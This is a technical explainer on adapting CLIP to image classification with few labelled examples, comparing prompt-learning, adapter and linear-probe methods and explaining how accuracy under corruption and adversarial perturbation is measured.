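# Few-shot adaptation of CLIP and its accuracy under perturbation

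## How does CLIP classify images, and what does accuracy under perturbation mean?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings an image's vector close to the vector of a fitting description. To sort pet photographs by breed, a user can therefore write down the breed names and, for each photograph, pick the name whose vector is nearest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user doesn't have to label any images. If the names alone don't give enough accuracy, the user can label a few images per class, usually between 1 and 16, and use them to fit CLIP to the task. This is called few-shot adaptation.

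Accuracy on a benchmark's own test images is only part of what a user needs to know, because later images may come from other cameras or websites, be blurred or compressed, or be deliberately altered by an attacker. Researchers have measured CLIP under all of these conditions, but their definitions of robustness differ so much that two percentages labeled "robust" can measure very different things.

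### Two encoders trained on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each network is an encoder, which maps its input to a vector. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. A Vision Transformer's name gives its size and patch size, so ViT-B/16 is a "base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and ViT-L/14 is a large one with smaller patches. The text encoder is a Transformer. Each encoder ends with a linear map that brings its output to the same length as the other's, so that the two can be compared.

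The training task is matching. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of image and text, of which N are real and the rest are wrong. For each combination the loss uses the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after both have been scaled to length one. With x_i for the scaled vector of image i, y_j for that of text j and τ for a learned number called the temperature, the image-to-text half of the loss is

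$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image i among all N captions in the batch. The other half of the loss runs the same calculation from each text to all N images, and training minimises the average of the two. The batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues first tried predicting the caption's exact words, which was much slower. Replacing word prediction with matching made a simple version of the model four times as efficient at learning to classify ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

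### The zero-shot rule

Classification reuses the matching task, with class descriptions in place of captions. The user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns the description of class k into a vector w_k. The image encoder turns the test image into a vector f. The probability of class k is then

$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, w_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(f, w_j)/\tau)}$$

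This is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Since the text vectors depend only on the class names, the user computes them once and reuses them for every image.

Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.25 with "a photo of a dog". *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that CLIP's temperature, τ, was 1/100 at the end of training. Dividing the similarities by τ gives scores of 28 and 25. The ratio of the probabilities is therefore e³, or about 20 to 1, which gives 95% for the cat and 5% for the dog. At the initial training temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would have given about 61% and 39%. The temperature changes how confident CLIP is for a given gap in similarity, but not which class has the highest probability.

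Gaps this small are common. *Modest-Align* (2025) used CLIP to score matched images and captions from four common datasets and found that the scores concentrated around 30 after division by 0.01, so even a correct caption typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.30. Small changes in similarity can therefore change the prediction. If a change to the image lowers the cat's similarity by 0.02 and raises the dog's by the same amount, CLIP predicts dog with a probability of 73%. The softmax runs only over the classes that the user listed, so a photograph of a horse would still receive probabilities for cat and dog that sum to one.

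The wording of the descriptions also affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine), and internet captions are rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any labelled ImageNet images.

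Averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched a linear classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on CLIP's image vectors with four labelled images per class, but the number needed to match it varied widely. On the flower dataset Flowers102 and the satellite dataset EuroSAT, a classifier trained on one labelled image per class already outperformed zero-shot CLIP, while another dataset required an estimated 184 per class to match it. Radford and colleagues also tried the simplest way of combining class names with labelled images, which was to penalise the few-shot classifier for moving away from the zero-shot one. They had little success, as tuning often led to a penalty so strong that the result was just the zero-shot classifier. They left better combinations to future work, and research on few-shot adaptation has largely been about finding them.

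### How researchers measure few-shot accuracy

Most of the literature follows a protocol that Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, built on Radford's. They draw 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class from a dataset's training images. These form the support set, and "K shots" means K images per class. They adapt CLIP to the support set, test it on the full test set, and average the results of three runs. The 11 datasets are these:

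| Dataset | Subject | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | general objects | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Caltech101 | general objects | 100 | 2,465 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,669 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | 8,041 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 102 | 2,463 |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 30,300 |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 3,333 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 397 | 19,850 |
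| DTD | textures | 47 | 1,692 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 10 | 8,100 |
| UCF101 | human actions (middle frame of a video) | 101 | 3,783 |

A "16-shot" result therefore uses 160 labelled images for EuroSAT and 16,000 for ImageNet. The average over the datasets weights each one equally, so a gain on EuroSAT's ten kinds of satellite image counts as much as the same gain on ImageNet's thousand kinds of object. With one shot, the EuroSAT support set is ten images, and accuracy depends heavily on which ten, so papers repeat the draw with several random seeds. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) still uses this protocol, with 11 datasets, the same five shot levels, three seeds and three sizes of CLIP.

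Any accuracy figure for CLIP has to be reported with the size of the model. With a single template, zero-shot CLIP scores 58.18% on ImageNet using a ResNet-50 image encoder and 66.73% using ViT-B/16. This difference of more than eight points requires no labelled images, and it is larger than many of the gains that adaptation methods report.

The choice of images for training and testing can matter nearly as much. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) uses ten datasets from another public distribution, with different splits and five seeds. Its copy of Caltech101 includes a background class that no description fits, which lowers zero-shot accuracy to about 4 points below the usual figure. Its copy of Flowers102 has too few training images for more than four shots. Every method in the benchmark receives the same support sets, so comparisons between them are sound, but the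 absolute numbers cannot be compared with those of Zhou and colleagues.

A second protocol tests whether adapting CLIP to some classes harms its accuracy on others. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) split the classes of each dataset into two equal halves, base and new. They adapted CLIP with 16 images for each base class and none for the new classes, then measured accuracy on each half separately. They summarized the two accuracies, B for base and N for new, with the harmonic mean, 2BN/(B + N), which falls when either is low. Averaged across datasets, zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 scored 69.34% on base classes and 74.22% on new ones, while CoOp, their own earlier adaptation method, scored 82.69% and 63.22%. CoOp's ordinary mean is about a point higher, but the harmonic means are nearly equal, at 71.70% for zero-shot CLIP and 71.66%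 for CoOp.

Zero-shot CLIP scores five points higher on the new classes without training on either half, so the new classes are easier on average. Equal scores after adaptation would therefore be a sign of lost accuracy on the new classes. Testing the halves separately makes the task easier, because the model chooses among only half of the classes. With all classes in the list, zero-shot accuracy averaged 65.22%, below both of its separate figures. Researchers have kept this design, and *PERL* (2026) uses it with the same ViT-B/16 encoder and 16 shots.

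### Three ways in which an image can change

In all of these tests, the support and test images come from the same collection. When they don't, the cause of the difference between them matters.

The new images may come from a different source, such as photographs collected in another way, drawings, or images of objects from unusual angles. The whole collection differs, with no individual image altered, and researchers measure the effect by testing the model on a second dataset with the same classes.

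Sensor noise, motion blur, fog or heavy compression can also degrade an image without anyone intending to mislead the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer averaged over a set of such corruptions, and approximates it with 75 of them, at five levels of severity for each type. The corruptions don't depend on the classifier, so the average fairly describes what a user can expect if the chosen corruptions resemble the real ones.

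Finally, an attacker may choose a change because it causes an error. The change can be too small for a person to notice and still be the worst one available for that image and model. Accuracy against an attacker should therefore be measured as the minimum across the available perturbations rather than the average.

A classifier's robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of its robustness to others. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many ImageNet classifiers and found that extra robustness to corruptions or attacks was largely uncorrelated with extra robustness to new sources of photographs. Attacks and corruptions are more closely related. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that researchers studying the two are working on essentially the same problem, and reports that training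 against attacks also helps with many corruptions. However, the same training significantly lowered accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast.

### Other systems use the same encoder

Developers build retrieval, detection and segmentation systems, as well as classifiers, on CLIP's frozen image encoder, whose weights they leave as OpenAI released them. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this concentrates the risk, because one small perturbation that corrupts the vector these systems share can affect all of them.

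Language models that accept images are the most prominent case. Developers usually build them by joining a pre-trained image encoder, often CLIP or its relative SigLIP, to a language model through a small connecting layer. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, still call this the dominant design, though they study two recent models, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, that have no separate encoder. According to *Robust CLIP* (2024), two widely studied open models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP's original ViT-L/14 image encoder.

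Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how attacks on images affect LLaVA's accuracy, using 500 images from each of four visual question-answering datasets. With the standard CLIP encoder, LLaVA averaged 54.55% on unaltered images and 14.04% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. At 8/255, under their strongest combination of attacks, the average was zero. The attacks ran through the entire system, so these figures alone do not show that the encoder caused the drop. Better evidence comes from replacing the encoder with one of the same size that others had trained on attacked images, and giving the remaining parts LLaVA's usual training. This raised accuracy under the strongest attack from zero to 25.92%.

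### Worst-case accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Defining accuracy against an attacker also requires stating which changes the attacker may make. Usually, the attacker may add any perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than a budget ε. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four steps in either direction.

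Worst-case accuracy then takes, for each image, the least favourable allowed perturbation, and averages over images:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

Here x_i is a test image, y_i its true class and ŷ the model's prediction. The bracket is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, and the norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An image counts as correct only if the prediction stays correct under every allowed perturbation. The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

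The minimum stands inside the average, and the order matters. Take two images, one of which fails only under perturbation A and the other only under perturbation B. An attacker who must use the same perturbation on both can spoil one of them, which leaves 50%. An attacker who may choose for each image separately leaves nothing. The definition describes the second attacker. ("Worst case" can also refer to the class or group of images with the lowest accuracy, which is the target of the worst-group methods that *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) lists, and which is a different quantity.)

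There are too many allowed images to compute this minimum by checking each one. A CLIP input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and at 4/255 each can take up to nine whole-number values, so the number of allowed images can have more than 140,000 digits. Smarter exact methods are also too slow in general, because the problem is NP-hard for each test image. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for a harmful perturbation, and report the accuracy that remains. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use "robust accuracy" for the true minimum and say that an attack only gives an upper bound on it. Many other papers use the term for the measured accuracy. Here, robust accuracy means the accuracy measured under a named attack, and worst-case accuracy means the true minimum.

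*New CleverHans Feature* (2018) explains why an attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy under perturbation. If the attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, the image fails, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. Doldo and colleagues saw the model misclassify some images only after thousands of search steps. A stronger attack can therefore lower the reported accuracy of a model that has not changed. A table that lists results separately for several attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. If two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified but cause errors on different images, the figure to report is the number that survive both attacks, which may be as low as 20.

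The LLaVA results show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. At 8/255, a single attack left the standard model with an average accuracy of 12.48%, while the combined attack reduced the same model to zero at the same budget. On TextVQA, one of the four datasets, the single attack left slightly more accuracy at 8/255 than at 4/255, 6.52% against 6.2%. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The search at the larger budget had therefore missed some of the more damaging perturbations.

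A lower bound requires a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction for a given image. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that also have such a proof is the certified accuracy. Worst-case accuracy then lies between the two measurements:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under any attack}$$

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this ordering to check its proofs. Accuracy under attack was above certified accuracy at every budget, as it must be if the proofs are right. The gap between the two can be wide, because a crude proof method can fail to certify safe images and a weak attack can miss vulnerable ones. If proofs cover 30% of the images and the best attack leaves 50% correct, nobody knows which of the 20% in between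 would fail under a stronger attack. Most results on CLIP have no proven lower bound, so a reported robust accuracy of 50% is compatible with any worst-case accuracy from 0 to 50%.

If there is a lower bound on accuracy, it holds for every perturbation within the budget, including random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes worst-case performance as this kind of lower bound, and adds that it applies only to the set of perturbations in the definition. The bound may not cover fog, which can change thousands of pixels by far more than 4/255, and it does not cover photographs from another source, which are not perturbations of any test image.

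## How can CLIP learn a task while its encoders stay frozen?

With both encoders frozen, CLIP still produces a vector f for each labelled image and a vector w_k for each class description. Methods can adapt it by learning better class vectors, adjusting the image vectors, or adding a term to the scores that come from comparing them. Training takes little compute because most of these methods can store the image vectors and reuse them at every step. Freezing the encoders also looked like the safe choice for years, because Zhou and colleagues found that retraining the image encoder on 16 images per class sharply reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Mrabah and colleagues now attribute such failures to the optimiser.

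### The linear probe, and what a class name is worth

The simplest method, a linear probe, ignores the class names. It gives each class k a weight vector u_k and a bias b_k, and scores an image by f·u_k + b_k. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(correct class) over the support set. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a probe for ImageNet has about a million weights.

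The probe does badly with few images. Huang, Shakeri and colleagues (2024), in *LP++*, tested it with ResNet-50 on the 11 standard datasets, drawing ten random support sets for each. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 58.89%. The probe reached 36.10% with one image per class, 46.99% with two and 56.72% with four, and only overtook zero-shot CLIP at eight, with 64.66%. With a better encoder, ViT-B/16, it overtakes zero-shot CLIP at four images per class. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, list 45.8%, 58.0% and 68.0% for one, two and four shots, against 65.1% for zero-shot CLIP.

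Labelled images can lower accuracy in this way because the probe learns the classes only from those images. Suppose the only labelled cat is a tabby on a sofa. The probe cannot separate the cat's features from the sofa's using that photograph alone, whereas the text vector for "a photo of a cat" comes from training on many captions.

Bensaid and colleagues put a number on what the probe throws away. They assume that the images of a class scatter around an unknown centre with variance σ², and that the text vector is a noisy measurement of the same centre with variance ρ². The best estimate of the centre from n images with mean f̄_k is then

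$$\hat{m}_k = \frac{n\,\bar{f}_k + \kappa\, w_k}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\rho^2}$$

The class name counts as κ extra images, and κ = 4 worked best for CLIP on validation images. The name should therefore carry 80% of the weight at one shot, 50% at four shots and 20% at sixteen. A linear probe never gives the name any weight, which is a large mistake at one shot and a small one at sixteen.

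The real vectors don't fit this model neatly, because CLIP's text vectors lie apart from all of its image vectors. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* found that 78.3% of the squared distance between a class's text vector and its image mean comes from an offset shared by all classes. This offset doesn't change which class scores highest, but it makes the text look less reliable than it is. Bensaid and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated κ from the support set alone. Averaged over 2 to 16 shots, CLIP scored 67.9% with images only, 70.9% with the estimated κ and 73.8% with κ chosen on validation images.

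### Learning the words around the class name

Prompt learning keeps the class name and replaces the words around it. In CoOp (Context Optimization), Zhou and colleagues swapped "a photo of a" for M trainable vectors, each the size of a word embedding, the vector with which the text encoder represents one word. With c_k for the embedding of the class name, the prompt for class k is

$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M, c_k]$$

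The text encoder g turns this prompt into a class vector g(t_k), which replaces w_k in the zero-shot rule. All classes share the same vectors v_1 to v_M. Training backpropagates the cross-entropy loss on the support set through the frozen text encoder and updates only these vectors. They contain 2,048 trainable parameters when M = 4 and 8,192 when M = 16.

At 16 shots with ResNet-50, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average. The gain was more than 45 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT and 4.77 points on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues also tried learning separate context vectors for each class. This suited some specialised datasets, such as aircraft models and textures, but with fewer than eight shots it mostly did worse than sharing the vectors across classes, because it has many more parameters to fit. The learned vectors are hard to interpret. For pet breeds, the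 nearest real words included "fluffy" and "paw", but together the words made no sense as a prompt.

CoOp learns few parameters, but training is slow because each step runs the class prompts through the text encoder and backpropagates through it. Huang and colleagues measured about 17 hours for 16-shot ImageNet on one professional graphics card, compared with three minutes for the linear probe. After training, the user computes the class vectors once and stores them, so classifying an image takes no more computation than it did before CoOp was added.

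### The price on new classes

In the base-to-new test with ViT-B/16 and 16 shots, CoOp's accuracy was on average 13 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's on the base classes, which were in the support set, and 11 points lower on the new classes, which were not. The drop was larger on some datasets, with accuracy falling from 59.90% to 41.18% on the new half of DTD's texture classes and from 77.50% to 56.05% on the new half of UCF101's human actions. Training optimizes the context vectors to separate the base classes but doesn't constrain the text embeddings that the same vectors produce for other class names.

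Zhou and colleagues blamed the fixed context and proposed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), in which the context depends on the image. A small two-layer network h takes the image vector and produces one extra vector, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

$$v_m(\text{image}) = v_m + h(f)$$

This brings CoCoOp's total to about 35,000 trainable parameters. CoCoOp scored 80.47% on base classes and 71.69% on new ones, for a harmonic mean of 75.83% against CoOp's 71.66%. When choosing among base and new classes together, CoCoOp reached 69.13%, CoOp 65.55% and zero-shot CLIP 65.22%. Extra capacity does not explain the improvement, because when Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context vectors, making it nearly as large as CoCoOp, its accuracy on ImageNet's new classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%.

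The image-dependent context makes classification slow. The text encoder must process all the class prompts again for each image, so the user can no longer compute the class vectors once and store them. In batches of 100, *MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) measured 15 images per second for CoCoOp and 1,353 for CoOp.

CoCoOp's image-dependent context may also be unnecessary. Khattak and colleagues retrained plain CoOp, which has no such context, with CoCoOp's training settings, including only ten passes through the support set. Its accuracy on new classes rose from 63.22% to 70.02%, which is four fifths of CoCoOp's improvement. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the image information in CoCoOp with fixed random noise, and accuracy improved on both base and new classes. CoOp's lower accuracy on new classes therefore seems to come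 mostly from overfitting, which a shorter or more restrained training run can limit.

### Holding learned prompts near written ones

KgCoOp, from *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), applies the restraint directly. It trains CoOp's context vectors but adds a penalty on the distance between each class's learned text vector and the vector w_k of its hand-written prompt:

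$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\|g(t_k) - w_k\|^2$$

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy, C is the number of classes and λ, usually 8, sets the strength of the penalty. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, KgCoOp was more accurate than CoOp at one shot (61.36% against 59.62%) but less accurate at sixteen (69.01% against 74.06%). The image-counting model predicts this, because a penalty of fixed strength that pulls towards the text helps while the text is the better evidence, but hurts accuracy once there are enough images to correct the text.

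ProGrad limits the direction in which the prompt can move during training, but not the distance. As *MSGCoOp* (2025) describes it, ProGrad updates the prompt only in directions that agree with the general knowledge in zero-shot CLIP's predictions. If a step based on the support images would conflict with that knowledge, ProGrad removes the conflicting part. Huang and colleagues measured average accuracies of 62.46% for ProGrad at one shot and 73.95% at sixteen, so it kept the advantage over CoOp with few images and lost almost no accuracy with many. *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* (2022), which introduced the method, reports similar averages of 62.61% and 74.28%. ProGrad was also the slowest method that Huang and colleagues timed, at about 20 hours for 16-shot ImageNet.

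*Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) still uses an anchor in the text. It trains shared context vectors while pulling each class's text vector towards a fixed target built from a bank of written concepts for that class.

### Prompts in both encoders

All of these methods leave the image vector as it was. MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning), the method that Khattak and colleagues proposed, inserts trainable vectors into the image encoder as well. It adds two vectors to the input of each of the first nine layers of the text encoder. For the image encoder it does not learn separate vectors, but computes them from the text prompts with a trainable linear map at each layer:

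$$\tilde{P}_\ell = F_\ell(P_\ell)$$

P_ℓ stands for the text prompts at layer ℓ and P̃_ℓ for the image prompts. Because the two are linked, the gradient from the image side also changes the text prompts. Nearly all of MaPLe's 3.55 million trainable parameters are in the nine maps, each of which turns 512-dimensional vectors into 768-dimensional ones.

MaPLe scored 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on new ones, for a harmonic mean of 78.55%. Unlinked prompts in both encoders reached a harmonic mean of 77.90% with about 31,000 parameters, so linking them added 0.65 points but used more than a hundred times as many parameters. A version that shares one map across all layers uses 0.41 million parameters and reached 78.11%. Classification ran about as fast as with CoOp, but training has to pass gradients through both encoders, and the user can't store image vectors beforehand.

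MaPLe was the first of these methods to beat zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy on new classes, by 0.92 points. Almost all of that gain came from EuroSAT, where accuracy on the five new classes rose from 64.05% to 73.23%. Across the other ten datasets the average gain was only 0.1 points, and accuracy on Flowers102 fell by more than five points. Later prompt learners have done better. The best result that Bensaid and colleagues list for this encoder without extra data is from DeAR, a 2026 method, at 85.9% on base classes and 79.7% on new ones. Other researchers have trained the same kinds of prompts on attacked images to try to make CLIP harder to fool.

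### Adapters and caches

An adapter works on the encoders' outputs, so it can run on vectors from a model whose weights the user has never seen. *CLIP-Adapter* (2021) trains a small network h on the image vector and mixes the result with the original:

$$f' = f + \alpha\, h(f)$$

The usual zero-shot rule then compares f′ with the text vectors. Setting α = 0 gives zero-shot CLIP, and a larger α gives more influence to what the network learned from the support set. For ResNet-50, the network has two layers with 256 hidden units between them, which makes about 524,000 weights. Huang and colleagues trained it on 16-shot ImageNet in about 40 minutes.

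*Tip-Adapter* (2022) removes the training. It stores the vector f_i and the label of every support image in a cache, and lets each stored image vote for its own class. The vote is larger when the stored image resembles the test image:

$$s_k = \frac{f \cdot w_k}{\tau} + \alpha \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = k} \exp\big(-\beta\,(1 - f\cdot f_i)\big)$$

The first term is the zero-shot score. In the second, f·f_i is the cosine similarity between the test image and stored image i, β controls how quickly a vote shrinks as similarity falls, and α sets the weight of all the votes. With β = 5.5, a stored image with similarity 0.9 has a vote of exp(−0.55), or about 0.58, while one with similarity 0.6 has a vote of exp(−2.2), or about 0.11. The first vote is about five times as large as the second, although the first similarity is only one and a half times as high.

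Whether the votes change the prediction depends on α. In the earlier example, a photograph had zero-shot scores of 28 for cat and 25 for dog. Suppose it really shows a dog, and its similarity is 0.9 to the one stored dog and 0.6 to the one stored cat. The dog's votes then exceed the cat's by 0.47, so α must be above 6.4 to overcome the gap of 3. With sixteen stored images per class at the same similarities, the difference in votes would be about 7.5, and α = 1 would be enough. The right α therefore varies with the number of shots and with how tightly a dataset's classes cluster.

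Without training, the cache adds little to CLIP's accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it scored 59.28% at one shot and 64.29% at sixteen, against 58.89% for zero-shot CLIP. *Tip-Adapter* reports that the training-free version falls behind trained methods as the number of shots grows, and introduces a second version, Tip-Adapter-F, which starts from the cache and trains its stored vectors. For 16-shot ImageNet with ResNet-50, these vectors contain 16,000 × 1,024 numbers, or about 16 million, far more than any prompt learner has.

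### Putting the text back into the linear probe

If the linear probe fails because it lacks the class names, the obvious repair is to add them. In LP++, Huang and colleagues changed the score of class k to

$$s_k = f \cdot (u_k + \alpha_k w_k)$$

The text vectors w_k stay fixed, and training adjusts the image-based weights u_k and one multiplier α_k per class. The weights u_k start in the direction of the mean of the class's support images. The multiplier starts in proportion to the average similarity between those images and the text vector, so a class whose name fits its images well starts with more weight on its text vector. Huang and colleagues also removed the need to search for a learning rate. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and an estimate of the loss's greatest curvature, computed from the support vectors, gives a suitable step size.

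At one shot, the same optimiser reached 35.55% without the text, 46.37% with every multiplier fixed at 1, and 63.43% with learned multipliers. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that each task needs its own blend. Some of the gain probably comes from scale. Their formula has no temperature, so with a multiplier of 1 the text contributes unscaled similarities such as 0.28 and 0.25, and a difference of 0.03 hardly affects a softmax. Their starting rule gives a class with an average similarity of 0.25 a multiplier of about 60, which magnifies such differences much as CLIP's temperature does.

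The table gives their results for ResNet-50, averaged over the 11 datasets, and the time each method took to adapt to 16-shot ImageNet.

| Method | What it trains | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 58.89 | 58.89 | 58.89 | none |
| Linear probe | class weights | 36.10 | 56.72 | 70.56 | 3 min |
| CoOp | context vectors | 59.62 | 67.23 | 74.06 | 17 h |
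| KgCoOp | context vectors, with a penalty | 61.36 | 65.73 | 69.01 | 4 h |
| ProGrad | context vectors, with restricted steps | 62.46 | 68.52 | 73.95 | 20 h |
| CLIP-Adapter | network on image vectors | 60.32 | 65.12 | 72.57 | 40 min |
| Tip-Adapter-F, fixed settings | stored image vectors | 61.29 | 66.02 | 73.82 | 6 min |
| Tip-Adapter-F, tuned settings | stored image vectors | 63.06 | 68.71 | 74.37 | 50 min |
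| LP++ | class weights and multipliers | 63.43 | 69.16 | 74.42 | 2 s |

LP++ has the highest accuracy in every column here, but its lead is small. At one shot it beats the tuned Tip-Adapter-F by 0.37 points, while its own results varied across support sets with a standard deviation of 0.90. CoOp's standard deviation was 3.11. The methods differ more clearly in time, and when the classes are fixed, it is hard to justify the long training of prompts over a classifier that takes two seconds.

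Another way to use the text is to set the probe's class vectors equal to the text vectors before training, as Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) did in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*. They also kept CLIP's temperature and rescaled the class vectors to length one after each update. Their method, ZS-LP, makes exactly the same predictions as zero-shot CLIP before its first update.

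### How many labels does a few-shot method use?

The two Tip-Adapter-F rows in the table differ only in their choice of α and β. Tuning these values raised accuracy by 1.8 points at one shot and 3.5 at two, but it requires labelled images that are not included in the usual count of shots.

Validation sets can be much larger than the few-shot support set. EuroSAT's standard validation split has 5,400 labelled images, while a one-shot support set has ten. For Food101, the figures are 20,200 and 101. A user with 5,400 labelled satellite images would obviously train on them. The problem is worse for ImageNet, because its usual test set is also its official validation set. Huang and colleagues say that several popular methods relied on large validation sets or even the entire test set to choose settings, and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues suspect the same of CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter.

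Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested how much existing adapters depend on tuned settings by using the best settings for one dataset on another. The adapters' accuracy fell as much as 21% below that of ZS-LP, the simple probe that starts from the text vectors. The researchers argue that a few-shot method is incomplete unless it can choose its settings from the support set alone. Their method, CLAP, adds a penalty to ZS-LP that keeps each class vector near its text vector. It sets the penalty's strength separately for each class, using the support images.

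This seems right as a rule for comparing methods, though it is stricter than many users need. Huang and colleagues compromised with a validation set as large as the support set, so their "one-shot" results use two labelled images per class. Bensaid and colleagues chose one configuration for all datasets and shot counts, using the full validation splits of ten datasets. When they reduced these to as many validation images per class as there were shots, no average changed by more than 0.3 points, because they had so few settings to choose.

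### Where frozen encoders stand in 2026

Bensaid and colleagues turned their account of the class name into a method called TASP (Text-As-Shot Probe). It is a linear probe that uses the text twice. Each class name enters the training set as an extra example with weight q, and a penalty draws the class weights U towards the zero-shot weights W₀:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{C(n+q)}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(f_{kj},k) + q\,\ell(w_k,k)\Big] + \frac{\lambda_0}{2n}\|U - W_0\|^2$$

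Here n is the number of shots, f_kj is the vector of the j-th image of class k, and ℓ is the cross-entropy of one example. Because the penalty depends on n, its pull weakens as the number of shots grows, unlike that of KgCoOp's fixed penalty. The loss is convex, and training on stored vectors takes 4.5 seconds for 16-shot ImageNet.

On CLIP's own ViT-B/16, TASP is good but not the best. It averaged 71.1% at one shot and 81.4% at sixteen, while MMRL, a 2025 method that adds learned vectors to both encoders, reports 72.7% and 84.3%. The picture changes with PE-Core-L, a newer and larger image-text model, whose zero-shot accuracy of 83.8% is already about level with MMRL's 16-shot result on CLIP. Bensaid and colleagues ran the older methods again on identical PE-Core-L vectors:

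| Method on PE-Core-L | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip-Adapter, no training | 84.5 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| LP++ | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| CLAP, original settings | 84.7 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| TASP | 87.1 | 89.4 | 91.4 |

At sixteen shots, the methods in this table differ by less than three points, but replacing CLIP's ViT-B/16 with PE-Core-L raised TASP's accuracy by sixteen points at one shot and by ten at sixteen. Much of this gain comes from a better encoder and not just a bigger one, since a PE-Core model the same size as ViT-B/16 reached 82.7% and 88.0%. One-shot learning can still lower accuracy, as LP++ scored below zero-shot PE-Core-L, just as the plain probe scored below zero-shot CLIP.

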